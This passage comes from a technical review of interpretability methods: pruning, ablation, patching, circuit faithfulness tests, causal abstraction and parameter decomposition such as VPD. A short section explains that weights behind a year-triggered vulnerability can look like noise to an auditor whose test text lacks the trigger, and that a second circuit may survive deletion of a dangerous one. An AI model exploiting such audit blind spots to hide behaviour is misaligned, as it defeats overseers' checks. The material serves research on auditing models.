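Removing the smallest weights first did much worse. But even 50 million weights is about 17 times as many as the original model has. Cutting the expanded model to 1% of its weights, roughly the original model's size, made its predictions much worse.

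A better ranking might not help much, because so many of the weights are useful. In a separate sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average and 12.7% had no effect. Most of the helpful weights help very little, so the 47.6% figure somewhat overstates the difficulty. By the study's estimate, keeping 2.4% of the weights would preserve 90% of the total benefit, and keeping 13.6% would preserve 99%. But 2.4% is still about 8 million weights in a one-layer model. The estimate also adds up the effects of removing weights one at a time, and removing them together may have a different effect.

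### Noise on which inputs?

Neither score can come from the weights alone. Turner and colleagues averaged effectiveness over 537 million tokens and helpfulness over a billion, because a typical weight helps on some tokens and hurts on others. A cheaper method, which Anthropic had used on larger models, multiplies each virtual weight by a measure of how strongly its two features are active together. *Circuit Insights* (2025) objects that the result then depends on the dataset and is no longer a purely weight-based reading. The objection is correct, but it applies to every method described here for telling interference from useful weights. A virtual weight is a fact about the matrices, and whether it is interference is a fact about the matrices and a body of text. (Whether all functions depend on context in this way is a wider philosophical dispute.)

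This matters for safety because the text may lack the inputs that an auditor cares about. For example, on text that never mentions 2024, weights that serve only the year-triggered vulnerabilities described earlier would score close to zero, and an auditor might discard them as noise. Olah and colleagues think it likely that researchers can ignore interference weights when they study a model's alignment, but they aren't fully convinced and say the claim needs serious scrutiny. They also mention a hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail. If so, an attacker could exploit weights that do nothing on ordinary text.

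### A better basis

Turner and colleagues suspect that the main obstacle is their basis, the set of units that the weights connect. Suppose a model has learned that tokens that end a word tend to precede tokens that begin one. With 1,000 tokens of each kind, representing this pattern takes a million virtual weights between tokens, all of them helpful, so no pruning method should remove them. A single weight between the two groups would represent the same pattern.

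Nobody has yet found such a basis for this model. The transcoder has some polysemantic features, and the attention heads are probably polysemantic too. Splitting the weight matrices into learned components would give different units, but Turner and colleagues expect similar interference between them. They argue that in a good basis, nearly all the virtual weights would be ineffective or harmful, leaving a small set of helpful ones to interpret. Recognising a good basis would therefore still take data.

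## How is a claim about a part's role tested?

GPT-2 small usually completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI). Suppose a researcher finds an attention head that attends to "Mary" and would copy any name it attends to, and concludes that the model uses this head to pick the recipient. The researcher can't tell from the weights alone whether this is right, and the tests that could settle it differ greatly in strength.

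### Examples and correlations

The weakest evidence is a list of inputs on which the part behaves as expected. If the twenty texts that activate a neuron most are all in French, the neuron might respond to French, to accented letters, or to anything that isn't English. The list also leaves out the neuron's weaker activations, which may have nothing to do with French.

A better test is to use the explanation to predict when the unit is active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) uses an automated version of this test. A language model reads texts that activate a unit and writes an explanation. It then uses the explanation to judge whether the words marked in other texts are the ones that activate the unit. A good score shows that the explanation describes when the unit is active, but it doesn't show how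 the unit's activity affects the rest of the network.

Correlations have the same limit. Jonas and Kording found transistors in their simulated chip whose switching rate was strongly related to the brightness of the last pixel drawn, but they knew from the chip's design that the ones they displayed had no direct connection with brightness. The correlation probably came from differences between stages of the game. Probes are correlational too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to social emotions in a dead fish. It reports an AI equivalent, in which a probe trained on a BERT model with random weights still predicts better than chance whether a film review is positive. The probe can do this because a random network preserves some information about which words it received.

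### Ablation and patching

Ablation gives stronger evidence because it is an intervention, but the researcher has to put something in the part's place. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compare the main options. Suppose that a head outputs 11 when the recipient's name comes first in the sentence and 9 when it comes second, so that its average is 10:

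- Zero ablation replaces the 11 with 0. This removes the information about order, but also a constant 10 that later layers may rely on.
- Mean ablation replaces the 11 with 10, which removes only the information about order.
- Resample ablation replaces the 11 with the head's output on another prompt, which might be 9. Later layers then receive the wrong order.

Zero ablation can put the network into a state it never enters on real text. A large effect may then show only that the network has broken down.

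Resample ablation is a form of activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the network into another. A researcher can run the model on the John and Mary prompt and on a corrupted one, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". Copying a head's output from the corrupted run into the normal run tests whether the model needs the head's information. Copying the output from the normal run into the corrupted run tests whether that information is enough to restore the preference for "Mary".

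Patching a single direction in activation space, rather than a whole part, can mislead. For example, a layer might have two numbers. The first is 1 when the subject of a sentence is plural and −1 when it is singular, but no later layer uses it. Later layers use the second number, which is 0 on all ordinary inputs. A researcher patches the direction (1, 1) from a plural sentence, with activations (1, 0), into a singular one, with activations (−1, 0). To match the plural sentence along that direction, the patch has to add (1, 1), which turns (−1, 0) into (0, 1). The second number is now 1, so the output changes. The network therefore appears to use this direction to determine whether the subject is plural, even though the output doesn't depend on it for ordinary inputs.

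*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) recounts a dispute about patching. Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that patching can activate dormant pathways and so misrepresent the mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied that the directions found by patching still let researchers predict and control the model. Both can be right, but only Makelov and colleagues' point bears on whether the network itself uses those directions.

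### Parts that cancel

Ablating several parts together can also give the wrong answer. Say that a model's preference for "Mary" over "John" is the sum of +3 from the rest of the network, +5 from part P and −5 from part Q. Ablating P and Q together leaves the total at +3, which wrongly suggests that neither part affects the preference.

| Parts removed | Preference for "Mary" |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
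| P | −2 |
| Q | 8 |
| P and Q | 3 |

A researcher might test the claim that P and Q are idle by removing both. The preference stays at 3, so the claim passes, although the model would choose "John" if it lost P alone. Testing parts one at a time fails when two parts are redundant. If either can supply the answer, removing just one changes nothing, so the researcher will wrongly call both idle.

In both cases, researchers can fix the problem by removing every subset of the supposedly unused parts in turn. Two parts have only four subsets, counting the empty one, but 20 parts have about a million. GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers have about 9 × 10⁴⁶. In practice, researchers have to sample subsets or search for the most damaging one, as Braun and colleagues do while training their decomposition. Even a test of every subset would cover only the inputs it was run on.

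Something similar to the cancellation example happens in real models. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, studied the published IOI circuit and another circuit in GPT-2 small that completes phrases like "from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. Replacing activations throughout the model with ones from corrupted prompts did less damage than replacing them in the circuit alone. Taken literally, this would mean that the circuit matters more than the whole model. Some heads in the IOI circuit make the right answer less likely, so opposing effects may be part of the explanation. But the pattern disappeared with zero ablation, and Shi and colleagues attribute it to artefacts of the test data.

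### How good is the best-known circuit?

The IOI circuit is the most studied circuit in any language model. Its discoverers ablated everything outside it and found that 87% of the model's preference for the right name remained. They ablated whole heads, although they had described the circuit as a set of connections between heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated only the connections outside the circuit, the typical score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit's preference for the right name was stronger than the full model's. The score was lower when they ablated at every word instead of only at the positions that the circuit's description leaves out, and when they replaced activations with ones from other prompts instead of with the mean.

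A circuit's score also depends on whether we compare total preferences or average the percentages from each prompt. Suppose the model's preference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 on the first and 2 on the second. The totals are equal, so the circuit scores 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. On real prompts, the scores vary so much that a few reach tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore match the model well on average but badly on many individual prompts.

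Shi and colleagues turned three requirements into statistical tests: a circuit should perform as well as the model, the model should be unable to do the task without it, and it should contain no unnecessary connections. They tested six circuits, two built by hand into small networks and four discovered in trained ones. The hand-built circuits met the requirements. Of the discovered circuits, one for continuing repeated text passed two of the three tests, one for completing Python documentation passed one, and the IOI and later-year circuits passed none. The later-year circuit could lose about half its connections without becoming less faithful.

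These circuits are still far better than chance. The IOI circuit was more faithful to the model than random circuits containing up to 90% of the model's connections. So the researchers had found something real, but which connections counted as part of it depended partly on how they measured it.

### Fresh inputs and planted mechanisms

An explanation fitted to one set of prompts should also predict what happens on others. If the IOI head works on new pairs of names in the same sentence, its success was not a coincidence involving John and Mary. If the broader claim that it finds recipients is true, the head should also behave as predicted in sentences with a different structure. The name-copying head in GPT-2 small, for example, would have looked dependable to anyone who tested it only on prompts made of repeated names.

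The most direct way to test a method is to use it on a network whose mechanism is already known. Jonas and Kording recommended this for neuroscience, using their chip as an example. They had a wiring diagram complete enough to simulate the chip perfectly, but standard methods still didn't reveal how it processes information. For transformers, a tool called Tracr compiles a short program into weights, so researchers know what the network computes and where.

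Even when a network is built from a known program, it isn't always obvious what counts as the right circuit. One Tracr network calculates what share of the characters so far are the letter "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Resample ablation replaces the position with an identical copy and changes nothing, while zero ablation destroys it and breaks the network. Whether the connection belongs in the circuit therefore depends on whether supplying the position counts as part of the task. Earlier researchers had included the connection, and three automatic search methods based on resampling failed to recover that circuit in full. When Miller and colleagues removed it from the reference circuit and had all three methods ablate connections, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

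Compiled weights are also much tidier than trained ones. InterpBench, a later set of test networks, partly addresses this by training networks to follow a known circuit. Researchers can also train a language model to have a known quirk, creating what is called a model organism, and test whether a method can find the quirk. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) finds that how interpretable these models are depends strongly on how researchers trained them, so success with one planted quirk may not carry over to a quirk that arises in another way.

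Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have done poorly in tests with planted features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, four SAE designs all accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three of the designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all among the most common, and the fourth recovered 43%. Rebuilding the activations well is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the right features.

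### What does a random network score?

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, but researchers can check whether a method gives worse results on a model that has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. In the larger models, the automated explanation scores for the random copies were close to those for the trained model. Scores fell to near chance only when the same word received a new random embedding each time it appeared.

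Many features in the random networks responded to one particular word, so the explanation "responds to this word" was correct. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while those in the random networks stayed tied to one or a few. The standard score can't distinguish these cases because any accurate description scores well, however trivial. A researcher who wants to show that a feature reflects something the model learned needs to measure that separately.

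Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language models and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In one version, they kept the SAE's directions close to random starting values throughout training. The partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal SAEs. On a test of editing facts by changing individual features, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for normal SAEs. The editing result is more surprising because a causal test should be harder to pass by accident.

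These comparisons take little compute. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that if a result on the trained network beats the results on 20 randomised ones, the chance of this happening by luck is 1 in 21, just below the usual 5% threshold. However, full randomisation is an easy test, because a method can pass it by detecting that training did something without identifying what. The paper therefore also suggests milder comparisons, such as randomising only one block of layers or using a partly trained copy.

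### Many explanations for one small network

Even if a claim passes all these tests, a quite different claim might pass them too. Méloux and colleagues studied this in networks small enough to check exhaustively. They trained one network, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logical steps in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

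They first ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to label the neurons in each with logical operations that fitted their activations, and found an average of 536 valid labellings per subnetwork. The same neuron can fit different operations depending on which outputs count as "true". For example, if a neuron outputs 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when exactly one is 1, and 2 when both are 1, it computes "A or B" with a cut-off of 0.5 and "A and B" with a cut-off of 1.5.

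They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that could hold the intermediate steps. They found 159 perfect placements, including some for each algorithm. Larger networks had more explanations, with the median number of labelled circuits rising from 38 to 910,000 when the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations but still left more than one, and choosing the simplest didn't single one out either.

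Some of these explanations may be compatible. A subnetwork that works alone may be one of several that the full network uses together, or it may do little in the full network. But the two labels for one neuron conflict, at least until someone examines which cut-off the next layer responds to.

These networks are tiny, and Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may be different. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, found a similar problem in GPT-2 small. Mahale searched for the IOI circuit under 15,840 combinations of settings from published software, 7,561 of which produced a circuit. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a statement about which layers were most important and how spread out the circuit was. The most common statement, in 41% of cases, had the early layers as most important, and the next most common, in 28%, had the late layers. Two circuits of the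 same size disagreed about the layers 27% of the time, compared with 38% for random circuits. The searches agree more often than chance would predict, but two competent analysts could still easily place the same behaviour at opposite ends of the model.

### Causal abstraction and maps that fit anything

Causal abstraction is a formal account of what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. Roughly, changing a variable in the algorithm must have the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network. Suppose the task is to answer "yes" if two pairs of letters both match or both don't, and "no" otherwise. A natural algorithm first computes L (whether the first pair matches) and R (whether the second does), then checks whether L and R are equal. For the input A A, B C, L is true and R is false, so the answer is "no". For D E, F F, L is false. Putting that value into the first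 run makes L and R both false, so the algorithm's answer changes to "yes".

A researcher can test whether a network works this way by copying the activations that supposedly hold L from the second run into the first and checking whether the network's answer also changes to "yes". This is called an interchange intervention, and the share of swaps that produce the predicted result is the interchange intervention accuracy. The test is stricter than ablation because the network has to give a particular new answer, rather than just a worse one.

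The variable L may be spread over many neurons, so researchers first apply a map that rearranges the activations into separate variables, usually a linear map such as a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if any reversible map is allowed, then under certain assumptions every algorithm that solves a task fits every network that solves it. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations in each layer, and that each layer has some activations that lead to each possible answer. A sufficiently complicated map can then identify the input from its activations, compute what the algorithm would answer after the swap, and output activations that produce this answer. The fit then comes from the map's computation rather than the network's.

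The problem also arises in practice. Sutter and colleagues used a flexible map to reach 100% accuracy for an IOI algorithm on language models with random weights, which can't do the task. But the map failed when they trained it on one set of names and tested it on different names, so testing on new inputs exposes at least this false success. Linear maps were more informative, because their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's ability during training. They are inclined to take this as support for linear maps but say they can't formally justify the inference.

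Defenders of causal abstraction can reply that it was always meant to be used with limits on the map. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) argues that whether a network implements an algorithm depends on which operations on the network should count. It adds that no pretrained language model was then known to hold a causal variable in a non-linear form. That is a practical reason to prefer linear maps, but a weak one, because researchers have mostly used linear methods to search for such variables.

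*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that even if an algorithm and a network agree exactly under all matching interventions, this does not show where in the network each variable is. Locating the variables also requires assigning each one its own separate part of the network, a condition that may fail.

### Useful without being unique

Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that uniqueness doesn't matter. By this reasoning, an explanation is good enough if it lets someone predict the model's behaviour and change it reliably, even if another explanation would work just as well. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics without difficulty, although the two describe the world in different terms, because they give the same predictions.

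The comparison is only partly reassuring because the two formulations agree in every situation, whereas two explanations of a network may agree only on the tests that someone has tried. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that the right kind of explanation depends on its purpose, but recommends that researchers report all the explanations that fit equally well instead of picking one. They can then narrow the set with more varied interventions. The paper adds that this ambiguity matters most to people who believe in a single true algorithm, since they need evidence that singles it out.

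An auditor who deletes the circuit behind a dangerous behaviour may leave behind a second circuit that can produce the same behaviour. This matters less to someone who wants to make a model more polite, because they can choose any direction that works and check the results.

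## Can weights be split into parts that each do one job?

A weight matrix can be split into a sum of pieces in many ways. For example, the two-by-two identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, is the sum of two pieces that each copy one coordinate. It is also the sum of two pieces that read and write along (1, 1) and (1, −1), each scaled by one half. Parameter decomposition methods choose among the possible splits based on which pieces the network needs on which inputs.

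Suppose only one of the two input numbers is ever non-zero. On the input (3, 0), the piece that copies the second number outputs zero, so removing it would not change the output. In the other split, the pieces output (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5), and the network needs both to get (3, 0). The first split is better here because it needs only one piece for each input instead of two. If the inputs were like (3, 3) and (2, −2), the second split would be better, even though the matrix would be the same.

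### Four requirements

Braun and colleagues want a decomposition to meet four requirements:

- The parts add up to the original weights.
- The network needs as few parts as possible on any given input.
- Removing the unneeded parts, in any combination and by any amount, leaves the output unchanged.
- Each part is as simple as possible.

Without the last requirement, the whole network would count as a single part. The third requirement prevents a decomposition from being a list of memorised answers. For example, with the same matrix and the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), someone could make up a separate piece for each input. One piece copies the first number, one copies the second, and one reads and writes (1, 1) at half strength, which turns (1, 1) into (1, 1). A fourth piece, the negative of the third piece, makes them all add up to the original matrix.

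Each input now seems to need only one piece. But if the first piece stays on with the third, the input (1, 1) gives (2, 1) instead of (1, 1), so the first piece is relevant to that input and the decomposition fails. Parts that cancel each other fail the same requirement, because they seem idle only when someone removes them together.

### From APD to SPD

The first method of this kind, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), appeared in January 2025. It treats all the weights of a network as one long vector and learns a set of vectors of the same length, called parameter components, that add up to it. For each input, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters, then keeps the top *k* and trains them to give the same output as the whole network.

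APD recovered the known mechanisms of some toy models, but *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) explains why APD was hard to use on larger models. Every component takes as much memory as the original network. The method works only for a narrow range of settings, and researchers have to guess *k* in advance. It also relies on gradients, which are often a poor guide to what happens when a component is removed completely.

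Their replacement for APD, Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD), came out in June 2025 and splits each matrix into rank-one pieces called subcomponents. For a matrix with 768 rows and 3,072 columns, an APD component needs 2.4 million numbers, while an SPD subcomponent needs only 3,840. A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, which lets the method separate computations in superposition. However, one mechanism may consist of several subcomponents, perhaps in different layers, and researchers have to work out which ones belong together.

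SPD also replaces the gradients with a learned estimate called causal importance, a number *g* between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent on each input. A value of 0 means that removing any amount of the subcomponent leaves the output unchanged, and 1 means that the network needs all of it. Small extra networks predict *g*, and the training procedure checks their predictions by ablation. It multiplies each subcomponent by a mask,

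*m* = *g* + (1 − *g*)*r*,

where *r* is a random number between 0 and 1. If *g* = 1, the mask is always 1 and the subcomponent stays intact. If *g* = 0, the mask can be anything from 0 to 1. If *g* = 0.6 and *r* = 0.5, it is 0.8. Training adjusts the subcomponents and the predictions together so that the masked network gives the same output as the original. It also penalises high values of *g*, since otherwise the extra networks could call every subcomponent important on every input.

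Bushnaq and colleagues used SPD to recover the known mechanisms in all of APD's toy models, and in two harder models on which APD had failed in practice. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended SPD to small transformers. It also describes a related method, Local Loss Landscape Decomposition, which looks for directions in weight space by reconstructing each example's gradients instead of the weights.

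### Adversarial ablation

Random masks are a weak test of the third requirement. For example, 100 supposedly unneeded subcomponents might each add a small error to the same number in the network, +1 for half of them and −1 for the rest. The errors cancel when all the subcomponents are on, and with random masks the total usually stays within about 6 of zero. But removing exactly the 50 with negative errors leaves an error of 50, and random sampling will almost never produce that combination.

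Braun and colleagues found that decompositions trained only with random masks do have such weak spots. Their method, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), therefore uses an optimiser to search for damaging masks during training. The optimiser adjusts *r* to make the masked network's predictions differ as much as possible from the original's, and the rest of training then changes the subcomponents to reduce this difference. The optimiser can't mask a subcomponent with *g* = 1.

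VPD writes each weight matrix as

*W* = *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + … + Δ,

where Δ is whatever the subcomponents leave out. The masked matrix *W*′ has the same terms, each multiplied by its own mask. Δ always has a causal importance of 0, so the network should be able to do without it on every input. Training minimises a weighted sum of five terms. In the table below, *D* is the KL divergence between the predictions of the original and masked networks, and *n* is the total of *g*ᵖ for one subcomponent over all the tokens in a batch.

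| Loss term | What it measures | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | *D*, with the worst masks the optimiser finds | 0.5 |
| Stochastic reconstruction | *D*, with random masks | 0.5 |
| Importance minimality | *g*ᵖ, summed over subcomponents and averaged over tokens | 0.0002 |
| Frequency minimality | *g*ᵖ log₂(1 + *n*), summed and averaged in the same way | 0.0001 |
| Size of Δ | average squared entry of Δ | 10,000,000 |

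The exponent *p* falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. At 0.4, a causal importance of 0.5 adds 0.76 to the third term, not much less than the 1 that full importance adds. The term is then close to a count of the subcomponents that the network needs.

The fourth term, a frequency penalty, is meant to separate unrelated jobs. If one subcomponent does two jobs, each on 32 tokens of a batch, its importance adds up to 64, and splitting it into two subcomponents leaves that total unchanged. But the split lowers the frequency penalty, before averaging, from 64 × log₂(65) ≈ 385 to 2 × 32 × log₂(33) ≈ 323. The term was partly a response to subcomponents that seemed to do two unrelated things, one when the value they read was positive and another when it was negative. Braun and colleagues say they are not confident that this or any of the other terms is the best choice.

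### A language model with 67 million weights

The main test used a four-layer transformer with 67 million weights, trained on a large public text collection called the Pile. VPD decomposed all 24 of its attention and MLP matrices, but not the embedding and final matrices. VPD could use up to 38,912 subcomponents, but only 9,972 remained alive, meaning their average causal importance was above one in a million. At a typical position in a text, about 205 of them had causal importance above zero.

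The table shows how well the decomposed model predicts text when Δ is left out. The last column gives the percentage of its training compute that the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

| Subcomponents in use | Loss | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| None (original weights) | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| All, with random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with *g* above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
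| Only those with *g* above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Using only the roughly 205 subcomponents that are supposed to account for the model's computation at each position raises the loss from 2.71 to 2.94. That makes the model about as good as the original was after an eighth of its training, as the last column shows. Late training lowers the loss only slightly, so even a small increase can mean losing what the model learned then.

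The adversarial results are worse. After 20 steps of searching for damaging masks, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83. It rose to 3.8 after 80 steps, 25 after 160, and 40 after 320. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens equal probability would score at most 10.8. Removing some combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents therefore leaves the model far worse than guessing uniformly, so the decomposition clearly doesn't meet the third requirement in full.

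Braun and colleagues reply that meeting it in full is too much to ask. In superposition, idle mechanisms always add a little interference, and an optimiser free to choose its masks can keep all the interference of one sign and remove the rest, as in the example with 100 subcomponents. They would still like to call those mechanisms unimportant. To stop the optimiser from tailoring its masks to the noise in a single text, they made it use the same values of *r* for all 128 texts in the evaluation batch. But the collapse at 160 steps happened under that restriction, so tailoring to single texts can't be the whole explanation. Braun and colleagues think much more robust decompositions are possible, but admit they have no satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough.

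### What the subcomponents respond to

Many of the subcomponents respond to recognisable patterns. One in the second attention layer responds to the word "it", another to "and", "or" and "but", and another to words for a position in time. To check this more systematically, Braun and colleagues gave a language model several texts in which a subcomponent was important and one in which it wasn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. VPD did about as well on this test as transcoders trained in the usual way, once the researchers ignored importance values below 0.1.

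In the second layer, VPD located attention to the previous token in a pair of subcomponents, one in the query matrix and one in the key matrix, that are spread over several heads. Removing the pair's contribution destroyed attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them. A head-by-head analysis would place the behaviour only in the one head that attends mainly to the previous token.

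### Why the princess lost "her" crown

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To find out how, Braun and colleagues kept the subcomponents fixed and searched for the smallest set that still predicted "her" under random and adversarial masks. The search left 150.

The researchers traced two main pathways by using gradients to estimate how strongly one subcomponent affects another. In the first, subcomponents in the first MLP layer respond to "princess", and attention in the last layer passes the information that the princess is female to "lost". Removing the last subcomponent on this pathway changes the model's top prediction to "his". In the second, subcomponents in the MLP layers respond to "lost" as a verb and make a pronoun more likely. One of the subcomponents on the first pathway also responds in unrelated contexts, including scientific ones, so not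 every subcomponent does only one job.

A second search, without the random and adversarial masks, found just six subcomponents, almost exactly on the same two pathways. Used alone, they give "her" a probability of 0.895, well above the original model's 0.586. They also work on "The lady lost". Researchers like to publish small circuits of this kind, but this one is misleading. When the optimiser was free to remove any of the other subcomponents, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. The six can produce the word if everything else is off, but in the real model many other subcomponents push towards other words, and something has to counteract them.

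The larger circuit was more robust, though adversarial masks still lowered its prediction from 0.586 to 0.443. Braun and colleagues do not try to explain all 150 parts. They repeated the search for "The prince lost his crown" and found that 95 of the 150 appeared again in the same positions. When they ran the princess sentence using only the six subcomponents that suffice for the prince, the model predicted "his". This is consistent with "his" being the default and "her" requiring specific evidence.

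### Rewriting an emoticon

If a subcomponent reads one thing and writes another, changing what it writes should have a predictable effect. Braun and colleagues found six subcomponents in the third MLP layer that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but not to colons elsewhere. They replaced one subcomponent's write direction with a direction that strongly promotes the letter "o". The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, ":o".

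For comparison, Braun and colleagues trained LoRA adapters, which are small trainable additions to a weight matrix, to produce the same effect as the hand edit. An adapter trained on 10 examples disturbed the nearby text less than the hand edit did, but disturbed text in general more. An adapter trained on 947 examples disturbed both less. The hand edit is still good evidence about the subcomponent, because the researchers chose the new direction by reasoning about the weights and needed no training to get the effect. It is less impressive as a way to edit models, and they call the example cherry-picked. The adapters also relied partly on VPD, because the researchers used the subcomponent's importance values to select the training examples.

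### Comparison with transcoders

A transcoder replaces an MLP layer with a new, usually much wider network, whereas VPD's parts are pieces of the original matrices. Braun and colleagues compared the two methods by replacing all four MLP layers at once. For the same number of active parts, VPD raised the loss less than transcoders did under all three ways of counting parts. The comparison somewhat favored VPD, because it was trained to match the model's final predictions, while the transcoders were trained to match each layer's output.

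VPD lost its lead when the transcoders were trained on final predictions too. The results then depended on whether each transcoder received the original model's activations or activations already altered by transcoders in earlier layers. Transcoders trained on original activations raised the loss by as little as 0.18 when tested on original activations, but by about 2.9 to 3.5 when tested on altered ones. Transcoders trained on altered activations did badly when tested on original ones. VPD raised the loss by between 0.32 and 0.42 throughout.

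Transcoders trained together probably learn to correct one another's errors. They then predict well, but we learn little about what each original layer does. VPD scored worse in the matched tests, but its stability matters more here, because a replacement that reproduces a layer's real computation should work with either input.

### Would another run find the same parts?

A larger transcoder dictionary tends to split a broad feature into narrower ones, so the number of features depends on how many the researcher allows. VPD seems to avoid this. When the number of subcomponent slots varied from half to four times the original, the number of subcomponents in use stayed at about 6,500 to 7,000 (by a slightly different definition of "in use").

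Even when VPD finds a similar number of parts in each run, the parts themselves can differ. Braun and colleagues ran VPD from five random starting points and matched each subcomponent with its closest counterpart in another run. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. It averaged 0.48 for write directions and 0.52 for read directions, compared with about 0.13 before training. Transcoders trained layer by layer reached 0.81, but those trained on final predictions reached only 0.44, so the training objective may partly explain the low similarity.

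Disagreement between runs could mean that VPD often misses the best decomposition, or that there isn't a single best one. Exact ties are possible even in the two-by-two example. If the inputs (3, 0), (0, 3), (3, 3) and (3, −3) are equally common, both splits of the matrix need one piece on half of the inputs and two on the other half, and each piece is needed equally often. None of the four requirements then favours either split.

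Braun and colleagues describe their components as strong candidates for a network's true mechanisms, but add in a footnote that this requires accepting that real networks have such mechanisms. They also suggest that there may be "an entire space of optimal parameter components", all faithful to the network. If so, a subcomponent could predict emoticons in one good decomposition without that decomposition being the only correct way to divide up the matrix.

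### Decomposing only what is needed

In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) look only for mechanisms that process chosen inputs, which avoids the computation needed for a full decomposition. A large catch-all piece in each matrix holds the rest of the weights, so the subcomponents no longer have to add up to the original matrix. During training, the catch-all stays on for ordinary text but can be removed on the chosen inputs, which forces the subcomponents to produce the right output without it.

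The researchers applied this to a 12-layer model that completes the lines of Python code "import numpy as" and "import pandas as" with "np" and "pd". The method found 248 subcomponents. Removing those specific to the two lines erased both completions and hardly affected the model's predictions on other text. When the researchers ran the decomposition on the two lines alone, without ordinary text, removing subcomponents did a lot of damage to predictions on other text.

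They then swapped the write directions within two pairs of subcomponents, one pair in an attention layer and one in an MLP layer. The edited model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", including in natural code. This is stronger evidence than the erasure because the decomposition had been trained to withstand removals but not swaps, and because the researchers predicted a particular wrong answer in advance. They report that they tried no other pairs.

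A broader test extracted everything that the earlier four-layer model uses for CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. It took about 7% of the compute of the full decomposition and produced 1,638 subcomponents. A model made only of these made roughly the same predictions as the full model on CSS but failed on English and other programming languages. One subcomponent responded to indentation in CSS but not in Python, so its response depends on more than the indentation characters themselves.

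Vigouroux and Sharkey point out that short memorised strings are easy targets. They also warn that if a model has two mechanisms for the same task, one may be enough to reproduce the output, and the other may end up in the catch-all.

### Components tied to features

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (*Weights Read and Write Features*, 2026) try to narrow the choice of decomposition by tying each weight component to a feature in the activations. In their method, Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition (ASPD), a component is active exactly when its feature is. They train the active components to reproduce the weight matrix's own output, so the training signal doesn't have to pass back through all the later layers.

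Cao and colleagues compared ASPD with VPD on one matrix in each of three models. In the odd-one-out test, where guessing scores 0.20, ASPD scored 0.62 on Google's Gemma-2-2B and 0.57 on Alibaba's Qwen-3-8B, while VPD scored 0.20 and 0.22. On the small GPT-2 model, VPD did better than chance, scoring 0.37 to ASPD's 0.68. They also removed the components with the strongest effect on a chosen feature. In the Qwen model, removing ASPD's components was 6.7 times as specific to that feature as removing random ones, while removing VPD's was no more specific than random.

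These results cast doubt on whether VPD works beyond small models, but they come from a rival team's run on a single matrix, which may understate how well VPD performs. VPD's parts were credible as pieces of the original network partly because they had to add up to the original weights and be removable in any combination. ASPD drops both requirements because Cao and colleagues found that adding terms to enforce them gave mixed or worse results. They also show that a transcoder is a special case of their scheme, so one could equally well describe ASPD as an improved transcoder.

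Some of their other evidence does involve the original weights. They decomposed all of GPT-2 small's attention and MLP matrices and looked for the circuit that identifies the recipient in sentences about John and Mary. In one attention head that earlier researchers had placed in the circuit, removing one pair of query and key components from the weights largely suppressed the attention pattern that the circuit relies on. Other components were less specific than expected. For example, one was for any token after a name, while the known mechanism requires one for the token after "John".

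### Sparse weight factors

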